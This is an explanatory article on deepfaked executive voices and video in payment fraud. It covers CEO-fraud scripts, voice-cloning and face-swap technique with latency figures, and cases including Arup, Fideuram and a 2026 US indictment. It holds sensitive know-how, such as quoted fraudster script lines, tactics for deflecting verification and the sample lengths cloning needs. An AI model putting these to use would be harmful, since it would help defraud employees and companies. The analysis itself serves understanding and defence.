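# Deepfaked video and voice impersonation of executives in high-value deals

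## What is a deepfaked executive, and how does one appear on a live call?

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Since 2019, fraudsters have used deepfakes to pose as chief executives, finance chiefs and company lawyers. They usually target an employee who can move money, and they want a large transfer to an account they control. The fake may be a voice on the phone or a moving face on a video call, and in either case it has to respond to the employee's questions.

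The script of these frauds is older than the technology, and the technology makes little sense without it.

### CEO fraud before deepfakes

In CEO fraud, someone posing as a senior executive tells an employee to make a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, counts it as a type of "business email compromise", a category that also includes false supplier invoices. IC3's 2016 public notice, *Business E-mail Compromise*, describes the usual form. Fraudsters hack or imitate an executive's e-mail account and send an urgent request for funds to the colleague who normally handles wire transfers, or directly to the company's bank. In a variant, someone posing as a lawyer makes contact about a confidential matter, sometimes at the end of the working day or week, when banks abroad are closing.

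The telephone version is similar. *Fraud Scams Targeting Employees*, a leaflet from Europol, the European Union's police agency, breaks it into six steps. A caller poses as the chief executive or finance chief. The caller demands an urgent transfer and absolute confidentiality, then mentions a sensitive situation such as a tax inspection, a merger or an acquisition. The caller then presses the employee to skip the normal authorisation procedure. Instructions follow later, by e-mail or from a third person. The employee pays, and the fraudsters move the money through accounts in several countries. An acquisition is a useful pretext because companies do keep acquisitions secret and close them against deadlines, which helps explain a request that should otherwise look odd.

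Fraudsters do much of the work before they send the first message. BACS's *CEO-Fraud*, from the Swiss federal cyber security office, notes that many organisations publish the names, roles and e-mail addresses of their staff, which makes it easy to work out who handles payments. Febelfin's *CEO fraud*, from the Belgian banking federation, adds that fraudsters ring or write to employees beforehand, posing as auditors or a government department, to learn the payment procedure. IC3 noticed that false e-mails coincided with the travel dates of the executives whose accounts the fraudsters had imitated, and that the sums resembled the company's ordinary payments.

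When a fraudster impersonates a boss by e-mail, an employee with doubts can phone the boss and listen for a familiar voice. Fraudsters therefore pretend the boss can't be reached, and Europol's *CEO/Business Email Compromise (BEC) Fraud* includes "I am currently unavailable" among their stock phrases. A fraudster with a copy of the boss's voice no longer needs that excuse, because a call that would once have exposed the fraud now seems to confirm it.

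Deepfakes still account for a small part of recorded losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only 135 of those complaints mentioned AI, and their losses of $30.3 million were about 1% of the total. That figure includes emails written by chatbots as well as cloned voices. It is also probably too low, since victims can report AI only if they noticed it, a problem the FBI itself raises about investment scams. Deepfaked video calls do occur in ordinary companies. In *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026), from the Association for Financial Professionals, a trade body for corporate treasurers, one survey respondent described a video call in which a deepfaked finance chief asked for an urgent payment over WhatsApp. A company rule requiring extra validation stopped the attempt.

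### How a company sends a large payment

A chief executive rarely enters a payment into a bank's system. *Reducing Payments Fraud* (Pallotta, 2016) describes the payment process at the Rockefeller Group, a property company where Pallotta was treasurer. One employee requested each payment, a second processed it, and a third approved and released it. The request required a form with the recipient's account details, a copy of the invoice and the original signature of someone with authority to approve the sum. Each employee had their own limit on the amount they could approve.

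*Implementing an Updated Payments Strategy*, a guide from the Association for Financial Professionals, describes a company that confirms a new recipient's bank details by telephone before making a payment. The person who confirms the details must be different from the person who registered the recipient. The guide also recommends that a more senior person approve higher-value payments.

Banks can build part of this into their software. Citi offers its business customers a "maker-checker" process, in which a payment that one employee has entered goes to a pre-selected pool of colleagues for authorisation. This kind of rule is called dual control, and it requires two people to check a payment separately and approve it. If both rely on the same phone call from the same supposed boss, the company has checked the payment only once.

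An impostor posing as an executive doesn't need a password. They can give an honest employee a reason to request a payment, vouch for a new account so that nobody confirms whose it is, or pressure the person who approves and releases the money, who may be reluctant to question a decision that seems to come from the top. The fake voice and face only have to be convincing long enough to deceive whichever of these people the impostor needs.

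### How software copies a voice

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, learned from recordings of that person. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, traces the term to work that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease.

A recording of speech combines the words with the sound of the speaker's voice, and voice cloning depends on separating the two. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) explains that a modern system uses an encoder to turn a recording into one representation of the words and another of the speaker's identity, sometimes called a voiceprint. A decoder then generates new audio from the words of one recording and the voiceprint of another.

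Engineers use this separation in two ways. The first is text-to-speech, which turns written words into speech. In the classical design that King describes, one stage works out how to say the text (turning "£1.99" into "one pound ninety nine"), a second predicts the acoustic features of the speech, and a third generates the sound wave. Many newer systems instead treat the text as context and produce the speech piece by piece as its continuation, a method borrowed from chatbots. The second way is voice conversion, in which someone talks into a microphone and the software produces the same utterance in another person's voice.

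The two methods are now similar enough that one system can do both. *TTSonic* (2026) presents a speech generator that normally uses a language model to turn text into speech, but bypasses it for voice conversion. It converts the speaker's utterance into a sequence of discrete units, then generates speech from those units using an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the target speaker sounds. The system was trained only on units and embeddings taken from the same utterance, but it could still combine one person's words with another person's voice, which is good evidence that it separates the two.

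For a fraud, the difference between text-to-speech and voice conversion is who controls the delivery. Written text does not determine how a person would say it, so a text-to-speech system has to choose. King gives the example "I like apples", in which a speaker might stress any one of the three words. With voice conversion, the operator makes that choice by speaking, and can sound impatient or amused as needed. The operator's vocabulary also comes through, as does any ignorance of the company.

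King judges that synthetic speech now sounds natural enough that it may deceive listeners, and calls this a step change after decades of gradual improvement. Current systems are also less predictable and less stable than older ones. The equipment has become smaller too. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-cloning system that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

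### How much recorded speech a clone needs

Half a minute of recorded speech is enough to clone a voice, and current systems accept less. They can do this because most research systems now use zero-shot cloning, in which software already trained on many other people's speech copies the target's voice from a short sample, without retraining.

*Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish text-to-speech system, describes tests using between 5 and 120 seconds of recorded speech from each of four speakers. The output's similarity to the original voice rose from a score of 0.56 with 5 seconds of speech to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. Longer samples made the output worse, and with 120 seconds it was close to gibberish, with a character error rate (a measure of how far the output departs from the intended text) of 0.90. The system therefore accepts samples of 3 to 30 seconds. When background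 noise in the sample was only 12 decibels below the speech, the model skipped between 29% and 49% of the words. These are machine scores from one system in one language, and they do not measure whether a colleague would believe the voice.

Executives are easy targets because there are often many public recordings of them. A chief executive gives interviews, speaks at conferences and presents results to investors, usually alone at a good microphone, and the company often posts the recording on its own website. One such talk contains far more than twenty seconds of clean audio, whereas a junior accountant may have no public recordings at all.

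### How a live face swap works

Live face-swap software replaces the face of the person at the camera with another face during a call. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent research system whose design clearly shows the stages of a swap.

The software first finds the operator's face in each frame and marks out its region. It then generates a new face, taking the identity from a picture of the person to be imitated and the expression, direction of gaze, tilt of the head and lighting from the live video. To blend the new face into the frame, the software gives it full weight at the centre of the region and reduces that weight smoothly to zero towards the edge, so that no hard seam appears against the operator's hair and neck. Finally, the altered video replaces the camera's picture in the call. Specialists call this substitution an injection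 attack.

A face swap changes surprisingly little of the video. Luo and colleagues swapped faces of varying resemblance into 64 videos and compared the results with the originals. The measured identity shifted a great deal, but the average numerical difference within the face region hardly changed, and a mild blur altered the picture about as much as a visible change of person did. Most of what the viewer sees is a real person moving naturally in a real room. The swap can be fast because the software can leave the background alone. Luo and colleagues' system runs at 20 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card and stays stable in videos of up to 10 minutes.

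*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) notes that face swaps made in real time remain lower in quality than those made afterwards, when processing time is not limited. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual faults: flicker, errors along the edge of the face region, an identity that drifts when the head turns far to one side, and trouble when something passes in front of the face. It cites the $25 million Hong Kong video-call fraud as its example of the threat.

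### Human-driven and automated fakes

A face swap is a human-driven fake, in which a live operator supplies the words and movements. In an automated fake, an AI model produces the words and no human operator takes part in the conversation. With no performer to copy, the software must generate the face's movements from the speech.

Commercial products already do this for legitimate purposes. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer et al., 2026) describes a service from Runway that turns a single image into a talking character that listens and replies. The paper reports a median delay of 2.13 seconds between the user finishing speaking and the character's voice reaching the user. The middle 80% of replies took between 1.45 and 3.00 seconds.

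That wait has several parts. The software has to recognise what the user said, compose an answer in text and begin to speak it. In the Runway service, an outside supplier's voice agent does all of this in a median of 1.42 seconds. Speech synthesis need not take much of that time, since the system in *Alania-2* produces its first sound in 83 to 114 milliseconds. If the voice agent's synthesis is about as quick, recognising the speech and composing the text take about 1.3 seconds, including the time needed to be sure that the user has finished. The video adds 0.49 seconds, and delivery over the network adds about 0.19.

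A human operator skips the slowest part. People in conversation answer after a mean gap of 208 milliseconds, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Voice conversion adds to that delay. *MeanVC* (2025) reports a total of about 212 milliseconds, with 160 to collect a chunk of speech and 52 to process it. *Zero-VC* (2026) cuts the collection time to 20 milliseconds, excluding processing time. The face swap runs at the same time as the voice conversion, so it adds delay only if it is slower.

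| Stage | Automated fake | Human-driven fake |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech and composing a reply | about 1.3 s (estimate) | 0.21 s (a person's normal gap) |
| Producing the voice | about 0.1 s (synthesis) | 0.21 s (conversion) |
| Producing the face | 0.49 s | alongside the voice |
| Delivery over the network | 0.19 s | 0.19 s |
| **Total** | **about 2.1 s** | **about 0.6 s** |

A genuine caller on the same connection would take about 0.4 seconds, so by these figures the human-driven fake adds 0.2 seconds and the automated one adds 1.7 seconds. The human-driven total is a low estimate because it combines figures from separate laboratory systems, and a slow face swap would increase it. When Firc and colleagues asked six people to perform simple gestures on camera with and without a live face swap, the sessions with a swap took a median of 1.0 second longer per gesture. The test measured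 movement, not speech, but it suggests that real set-ups add more delay than the total in the table.

The total delay before an automated reply is likely to fall. Agarwal and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a commercial voice agent took 1.30 seconds to answer and Moshi, a research model that works directly in speech, took 0.27. If an agent as fast as Moshi drove the same face, the total delay would be about 0.95 seconds. Even at two seconds, an employee may well blame the connection. Interruptions are harder to attribute to the connection. When a user interrupts, the Runway character keeps talking for a median of 0.78 seconds after the voice agent detects the interruption, because the system has already begun to generate those frames.

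The two kinds of fake also differ in cost. Each Runway conversation occupies four H100 processors, expensive chips made for data centres, whereas the face swap of Luo and colleagues needs one consumer graphics card and a person willing to sit at the computer. Hiring that person is a small obstacle for a single call worth millions, but a bigger one if the fraud needs hundreds of calls or a conversation that goes on for months.

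### A real person or an invented one

The fakes described so far are impersonations: they pose as a particular real person, who can in principle be asked whether the contact is genuine. A synthetic persona is an identity presented through generated voice, face and text. Here the term means an invented person unless the text states otherwise. The supposed lawyer in IC3's notice could be an impersonation of a partner at a real firm or an invented person.

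A deepfake of an invented person requires no recordings. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can design a new voice as well as clone an existing one. King describes related research on voice anonymisation, which disguises a speaker as a "pseudo speaker" who ideally resembles no known individual. The face need not belong to a real person either, because the Runway service can animate any single image.

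An impostor uses a real executive's authority, so an employee who thinks the chief executive is on the line may act within the hour. However, one call to the real executive ends the fraud. An invented person can't be exposed that way, but has no existing authority and must earn trust from nothing, through documents, introductions and repeated contact that other people can check.

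## How did the cloned-voice calls and the Hong Kong video conference work?

### The 2019 calls to a British energy firm

The first widely reported fraud using a cloned executive's voice took place in March 2019. The chief executive of a British energy firm took a phone call from someone he believed to be his boss, the chief executive of the firm's German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The details come from The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). Its main source was Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which declined to name the companies.

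The fraudsters rang three times. Once the payment had gone through, they called to say that the parent company had sent money to reimburse the British firm. Later that day they called again, still posing as the boss, and asked for a second payment. By then the reimbursement, which the executive could check for in his firm's bank account, had not arrived, and the call came from a number in the wrong country, Austria. The executive became suspicious and did not pay again. Nothing in Kirsch's account suggests that the voice had become less convincing by the third call.

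Kirsch said that the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Many people can imitate a German accent, but the melody is more personal, and the executive could judge it only from his memory of earlier conversations. He was on the phone, so he couldn't see the caller's face, and he had an hour to pay.

The claim that software produced the voice is plausible, but it rests on Euler Hermes, and nobody in the Journal's report could confirm it. According to *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams*, a guide from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, the case became public only through the insurer's comments. Kirsch believed that the fraudsters had used a commercial voice generator. He had tried one such product on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. His test is decent evidence that the fraud was possible with 2019 software,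 but weak evidence that it happened that way. A good mimic might have managed the same call, and the Journal mentions no recording that an expert could examine. By the time the Journal published its report, the police investigation had ended with no suspects identified.

It is also unclear how the caller answered the executive's questions. The Journal raised the possibility that bots did so, but a person seems more likely, given how weak chatbots were in 2019. If so, that person probably spoke the replies, since typing them would have caused awkward pauses.

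The money went from the Hungarian account to Mexico and then to other places. The Journal reports no recovery, but Euler Hermes paid the firm's claim in full. ICAEW says the executive sent the money to close an acquisition, while the Journal says it was a payment to a supplier. The Journal's version is closer to the source, and the acquisition detail may come from a larger fraud the following year.

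### The branch manager and the $35 million acquisition

That larger fraud took place in January 2020, and writers often describe it as the deception of a bank manager into sending $35 million. The fullest official description is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021). The department filed it with a federal court in Washington to get the power to collect the records of two American bank accounts for prosecutors in Dubai, who were investigating suspected money laundering. The application repeats the Emirati authorities' allegations and is not a court finding.

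According to those authorities, the manager of a company's branch received a call on 15 January 2020 that seemed to come from headquarters. The caller, who sounded like the company's director, said that the company was about to acquire another company and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner had authority to coordinate the procedures. The manager also received e-mails with the same information, which he took to be from the director. Zelner then sent several e-mails, along with a letter in which the director appeared to authorise him to act. When Zelner asked him to send $35 million to several accounts as part of the acquisition, the manager followed his instructions.

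The fraudsters needed the cloned voice only to announce an acquisition and introduce a lawyer, and they could do most of the rest in writing. The manager may well have felt that he had checked the story, since the call supported the e-mails and the letter supported Zelner. But all of these came from the fraudsters, so their agreement was not evidence that the story was true.

Later accounts disagree about who the manager was and where he worked. The Justice Department's application calls him the "Victim Company's branch manager" and never describes him as a banker. ICAEW describes him as the branch manager of a bank in the United Arab Emirates. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the relevant passage of the application in full but still calls him the company's banker. *Unnamed Japanese firm*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue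 of harms involving AI, describes him as a bank manager based in Hong Kong who worked for a Japanese company. The application mentions the Emirates as the country investigating the money laundering, so the Emirati bank is probably a misreading. Hong Kong may be right, but the application doesn't identify the company or the location of the branch.

The $35 million figure is better supported. Zelner asked for that amount and the manager complied, but the application does not list the transfers, so it is unclear whether the full amount was sent. Emirati investigators traced the money through numerous accounts and alleged that at least 17 people, some unidentified, had taken part. Two payments totaling about $416,000, just over 1% of the $35 million, reached the United States on 22 January, a week after the call. The application does not mention recovering the rest or explain how the investigators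 concluded that the defendants had used what it calls "deep voice" technology.

A later case in Dubai is easy to confuse with this one because the method and total were similar, but Al Shouk reports no link to the events of 2020 in *Dubai Police arrest gang accused of using AI to steal $36m* (2023). According to the article, police arrested 43 people accused of belonging to an international syndicate. Police allege that the gang hacked an East Asian company's e-mail, copied its directors' voices and told branch managers to send $19 million to Dubai for a confidential acquisition. Investigators watching the suspects then found a second company that had lost $17 million in the same way.

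Police in Dubai say they recovered the money and returned it to the victims, an unusually good outcome. A lawyer for the first company reported the fraud through the force's online crime platform, and officers quickly traced the transfer to an account whose holder had opened it in 2018 and then left the country. By then the gang had already begun moving the money between accounts and withdrawing it.

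### Arup in January 2024

When the Journal covered the 2019 case, Irakli Beridze, who led a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, imagined the same trick on a video call, with the boss's voice and familiar expressions. "Then you wouldn't have any doubts at all," he said. Less than five years later, a video call dispelled the doubts of an employee at Arup, the London-based engineering and design firm.

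The employee worked in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office. Kong's *'Everyone looked real'* says that in mid-January 2024 he received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The most authoritative account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Secretary for Security to a legislator in June 2024. It identifies the first contact as a phishing e-mail inviting the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) adds that he had also received social media messages.

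The employee was suspicious at first, but police said he felt reassured once he saw other people on the call who "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized", in the words of a CNN report cited in Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. A secret request from a finance chief alone would have looked like typical CEO fraud. The presence of several familiar colleagues who already seemed to know about the transaction made it look like ordinary company business, even though a confidential deal should arguably have involved fewer people.

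The fraudsters called the conference an "encrypted trading meeting". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard described it in a report of the police briefing, *$200m lost following CFO's order in meeting*. The supposed finance chief spent most of the time giving investment instructions and telling the employee to transfer money to various bank accounts. The participants posed as busy senior executives so that the employee would be reluctant to interrupt. They asked him to introduce himself briefly and gave him no other opportunity to take part. The meeting then ended abruptly, and the fraudsters sent further payment instructions through a messaging app.

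Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totalled HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), an average of $1.7 million each. The government's reply describes the employee as authorising the payments himself but doesn't mention whether a second person had to approve them, so the reply doesn't show whether Arup had dual control over these accounts and the fraudsters got round it.

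They may have had the means to do so, because the conference was only one part of the fraud. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan, of the police cyber security and technology crime bureau, said that the employee's colleagues had also been deceived. The fake finance chief had contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, by email and in one-to-one video calls. Arup wrote in its *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) that criminals used "fake voice, signatures and images". The forged signatures suggest that someone also received documents, as the branch manager in 2020 received a letter of authorisation.

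The fraud came to light when the employee contacted head office in Britain, but accounts of the timing differ. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, says a week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiries. The Standard reported a week of transfers, then another week before the employee contacted head office. The Standard's longer timeline fits the other dates better, since the first message arrived in mid-January and police received a report on 29 January, according to an AFP story in Hong Kong Free Press. If it is right, the fraudsters had about a week after the last transfer to move the money on.

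Police publicised the case in February without naming the company. The press identified Arup in May, and the firm then confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. It said nobody had compromised its internal systems, which is consistent with a fraud that worked by persuading staff. It would not confirm the sum, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*. In December, Arup (2024) put the cost of the fraud at £25.4 million, including associated costs. The transfers were worth about £20 million, so the other costs were roughly £5 million if the firm had recovered nothing by then.

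Police had made no arrests when they publicised the case, and they were still investigating it in June 2024. The Secretary for Security's reply listed three deepfake frauds reported since the start of 2023. Police had solved only the smallest, arresting nine people after a local syndicate allegedly used face-swapping software to apply for HK$200,000 in online loans. According to Building, a British trade magazine, Arup's accounts for the year to March 2025 describe its own fraud as resolved and record no further exceptional cost, but this does not establish that anyone was caught or that Arup got its money back.

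### Was the Arup conference live?

The Hong Kong police have said from the beginning that the conference was prerecorded. Chan told reporters in February 2024 that the fraudsters had recorded the videos beforehand and that there was no dialogue with the employee. The government's reply in June repeated that the conference was a recording, with "no interaction between the informant and the fraudster". Some later accounts still describe it as live. ETC Journal (2025), for example, refers to a "multi-participant, real-time deepfake meeting".

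The police account deserves more weight because police had the employee's own description of the meeting, while ETC Journal was summarising press reports. An account in which the fakes never answered the employee is also not obviously self-serving, since someone who has just lost HK$200 million has some reason to remember them as more lifelike than they were. But the government's reply gives no technical grounds for the conclusion and no indication of whether anyone kept a copy of the conference.

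A recording could have allowed for the employee's introduction of himself, which seems at first to contradict the police account. The fake finance chief could ask the newcomer to say who he is, and the video could then show everyone appearing to listen for half a minute before the finance chief moves on to business. Almost anything the employee said would fit. He would come away feeling that he had taken part in a meeting, although nobody had responded to anything he said.

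Accounts of the technique vary as well. Chan believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices, according to International Business Times UK's *Company Loses $25 Million in Deepfake Scam*. If so, much of the picture may have been real footage of the executives. China Daily (2024) instead described software that placed the executives' faces on other footage, with recorded voices and possibly a script. The fraudsters could have prepared either kind of video before the meeting.

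Police said that every participant except the employee was fake, but they gave the number only as four to six. It is unclear how much each fake participant did. According to The Standard, the employee recognised some of them because they resembled staff of the head office's finance department. The government's reply mentions public video and audio of only the finance chief, while Chan spoke of several people whose recordings the fraudsters had found on YouTube. Finance staff usually appear in far fewer public videos than a finance chief, and a fake colleague who only listens needs a moving face but no cloned voice, so some of the fakes may have done little more than listen. If the employee did find that his colleagues sounded right, at least one of them probably spoke.

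The Arup fraud is strong evidence that a recorded meeting can persuade a finance employee to move a very large sum, but poor evidence that fraudsters in January 2024 could impersonate several people in a live video conversation. A fraudster who prepares a recording can take days over it, discard any version in which the face flickers, and use software far too slow for a live call. The recording also doesn't need an operator who knows the company well enough to improvise. A live fake has to respond almost at once, with no chance to redo a mistake. Firc and colleagues cite the case as an example of the threat from live face swaps, but according to the police, nobody in the conference was using one.

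A recording can't respond to an unexpected question or request. The precautions in the government's reply include asking a caller to turn their head and testing them with questions about the subject of the conversation, either of which would probably have exposed the fake finance chief. The fraudsters reduced this risk by staging a meeting of busy superiors in which a junior participant would hesitate to speak. When they had to respond to the employee during the week of transfers, they used text messages, which required no deepfake.

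A smaller fraud a few months later suggests that this approach can work without several fake colleagues. In May 2024 an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong joined a video conference with a supposed finance chief from the British head office. The meeting lasted nearly 30 minutes, and the employee was told to transfer almost HK$4 million to a local account. Police believe that the fraudster altered public videos of the executive and played them during the meeting. Half an hour is a long time for a recording to go unchallenged, but the reply does not describe what the employee said in the meeting.

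It is harder to tell whether the one-to-one video calls with other Arup staff used a live fake or a recording. Avoiding questions is more difficult with only one other person on the call, so if the Arup fraud involved a live fake, it was most likely in these calls. But the May fraud shows that police think a recording can work in a one-to-one meeting too, and The Standard's report doesn't indicate how long the Arup one-to-one calls lasted or whether the false finance chief answered questions.

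## How do the larger frauds use a secret acquisition and a false lawyer?

Two cases that became public in the autumn of 2026 involve much larger sums than the Arup fraud. In the first, an Italian private bank sent about €95 million abroad in three days. In the second, American prosecutors allege that a group took about $129 million from companies in several countries. No connection between them has been reported, but both resemble the $35 million fraud of 2020, in which a superior announced a secret acquisition and a lawyer then handled the details.

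### Three days at Fideuram

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, and manages about €450 billion. The newspaper Corriere della Sera revealed the fraud in September 2026, seven months after it happened. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the fullest day-by-day account, in a summary of a seizure decree from the Court of Milan.

On Monday 23 February, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. The number was not the one Molesini had for Messina, but according to Williams, the message's familiar tone and references convinced him. The impostor wrote that Intesa was urgently acquiring an international bank, and that the deal had to go through Fideuram because a leak would ruin it.

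Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports a second excuse, that technical problems were preventing Intesa from acting directly. It also explains that the sum the fraudsters wanted, close to €100 million, alarmed no one because it is normal for a deal of this kind and was well within Fideuram's means.

Molesini then got a call from someone posing as Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the Italian practice of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. Molesini knew the real Nastasi personally, and Nastasi had nothing to do with the fraud. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports that the voice seemed credible to Molesini because the fraudsters had copied Nastasi's with AI. The false lawyer asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement. He also sent a power of attorney, with what looked like the signatures of Intesa's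 top management, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper.

As chairman, Molesini could not send the bank's money himself, so he turned to Fideuram's head of finance and treasury. The fraudsters had also prepared this man. Someone posing as the company's chief executive had told him on WhatsApp that Molesini would be in touch about urgent and confidential transfers, and Molesini's request matched that message.

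This part of the fraud needed no deepfake. The treasury head was dealing with the real chairman, Molesini, who believed the deal was genuine. If the treasury head had called him back on a known number to check, Molesini would have confirmed it.

Fideuram made the first payment the same day, sending €4.98 million to a Portuguese company called Vertentarticulada at the Portuguese bank Banco BPI. On 24 February it made six more payments to other Portuguese companies. On 25 February it made four payments, totalling €42.565 million, to a company called Goldspring at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. Williams does not give the sum of the six payments on 24 February, but the decree's total of €95.18 million for all eleven transfers implies about €47.6 million.

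The average payment grew from €5.0 million on the first day to €7.9 million on the second and €10.6 million on the third. The fraudsters may have wanted to see a smaller payment go through before risking larger ones.

On 25 February the Portuguese bank Banco BPI told Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's own checks then exposed the fraud. Banco BPI's staff had not received a message from a chief executive or a call from a lawyer. They could see only large sums arriving in the accounts of companies that presumably had no history of receiving such amounts.

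### How much Fideuram lost

Early reports of the fraud differ from the decree. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

| | Reuters' sources | Milan decree, as summarised by Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Sent abroad | €95 million | €95.18 million |
| Recovered | about €53 million | €42.565 million returned, €13.1 million blocked |
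| Missing | about €36 million | about €39.5 million |
| Main destinations | China and Hong Kong | Portugal (about €52.6 million), then Hong Kong (€42.565 million) |
| First to notice | Fideuram | Banco BPI |

The decree's figures are more reliable because they add up, while the Reuters figures leave about €6 million unexplained. The €53 million is probably the sum of two rounded amounts in the Italian press, since Sky TG24 reports more than €40 million blocked in China and €13 million frozen in Portugal. Subtracting €53 million from €95 million leaves €42 million, so the €36 million figure must have come from somewhere else.

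La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also puts the loss at €39.5 million, and the bank's accounts are consistent with that figure. In the first half of 2026, the bank set aside €38 million for charges outside its ordinary business, compared with nothing a year earlier, according to Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), a summary of a report in the newspaper La Verità.

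The disagreement over who noticed first may be partly about emphasis. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), like Reuters, credits Fideuram's internal controls. Those controls may well have identified the fraud and set off the recovery, but according to the decree, this happened after another bank had raised the matter and all or most of the money had left. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) says the transfers left within a few hours, which would have left little time for anyone to intervene, but Fideuram had two full days according to the decree's dates.

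How much Fideuram recovered seems to have depended on how soon the warning came after each transfer. It recovered all the money sent to Hong Kong, which had left on the day of the warning. Of the money sent to Portugal on the previous two days, only about a quarter was still at Banco BPI. The rest passed through foreign accounts and payment companies and ended up on cryptocurrency platforms. Milan prosecutors worked with colleagues in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, to secure the €13 million in Portugal, and a Milan judge ordered its seizure.

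The decree identifies one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli citizen. Investigators traced at least $4,260 of the converted money, a tiny fraction of the missing millions, to an online casino account in his name. They have not yet established whether he controlled the account, and Sky TG24 notes that the name may be false. Reuters reports that neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. Molesini resigned as chairman in March, citing personal reasons.

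Two other banks may have been targeted besides Fideuram. La Stampa names Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank as victims, and il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts those cases at €24 million and €2 million.

### The American indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men: Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police had arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain in June and August, and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom in September. Requests to extradite all three to the United States are pending. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), each man faces seven counts, including wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. No court has tried the case, so the prosecutors' claims about the scheme are still allegations.

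The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean software that imitates a voice or a face. The term is confusing because superintelligence usually means a machine far more capable than any human being. Most people would write "artificial intelligence", as the indictment itself does, according to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, which quotes from it at length.

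Prosecutors say that the group ran the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026 and targeted thousands of companies. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the usual sequence. An employee, often in accounting, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, the group used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm. Another impostor played the lawyer and eventually told the employee where to send the money.

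Brinsa describes one of these emails, which an employee of a New York investment bank received on 8 October 2024. It began, "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on." It came through an electronic signature service with a confidentiality agreement attached, and it named an outside lawyer whom the employee should call to arrange a "compliance call" for later that day. An employee used to receiving contracts this way would have seen nothing strange in it. The group first wanted a signature, which people give more readily than $2.85 million because it costs the company nothing.

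Brinsa reports that, according to the indictment, the impostors usually took the name of a practising lawyer, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms. An employee who looked up the name would have found a genuine online profile. This check confirms that the lawyer exists, but not that the lawyer is the person on the phone.

Prosecutors say that Soall mostly posed as lawyers from the United Kingdom and worked from a handwritten script entitled "Lawyer Call". In one passage, the lawyer explains that confidentiality matters even more than usual because the company being bought is listed on a stock exchange, and mentions insider trading. The script then has an answer for an employee who wants to know which colleagues know about the deal. The lawyer is to say, "XYZ said you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd," where XYZ stands for the chief executive, and that nobody else has signed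 yet.

The line works well because it makes the question sound expected, so the employee has no reason to think it was shrewd to ask. It also explains why no colleague has heard of the deal, since none of them has signed the agreement. An employee who then consulted a colleague would be breaking that agreement and going against what appear to be the boss's wishes.

The alleged thefts totaled about $129 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), republished by radio station WADK, lists the losses of six unnamed victims described in the indictment.

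| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
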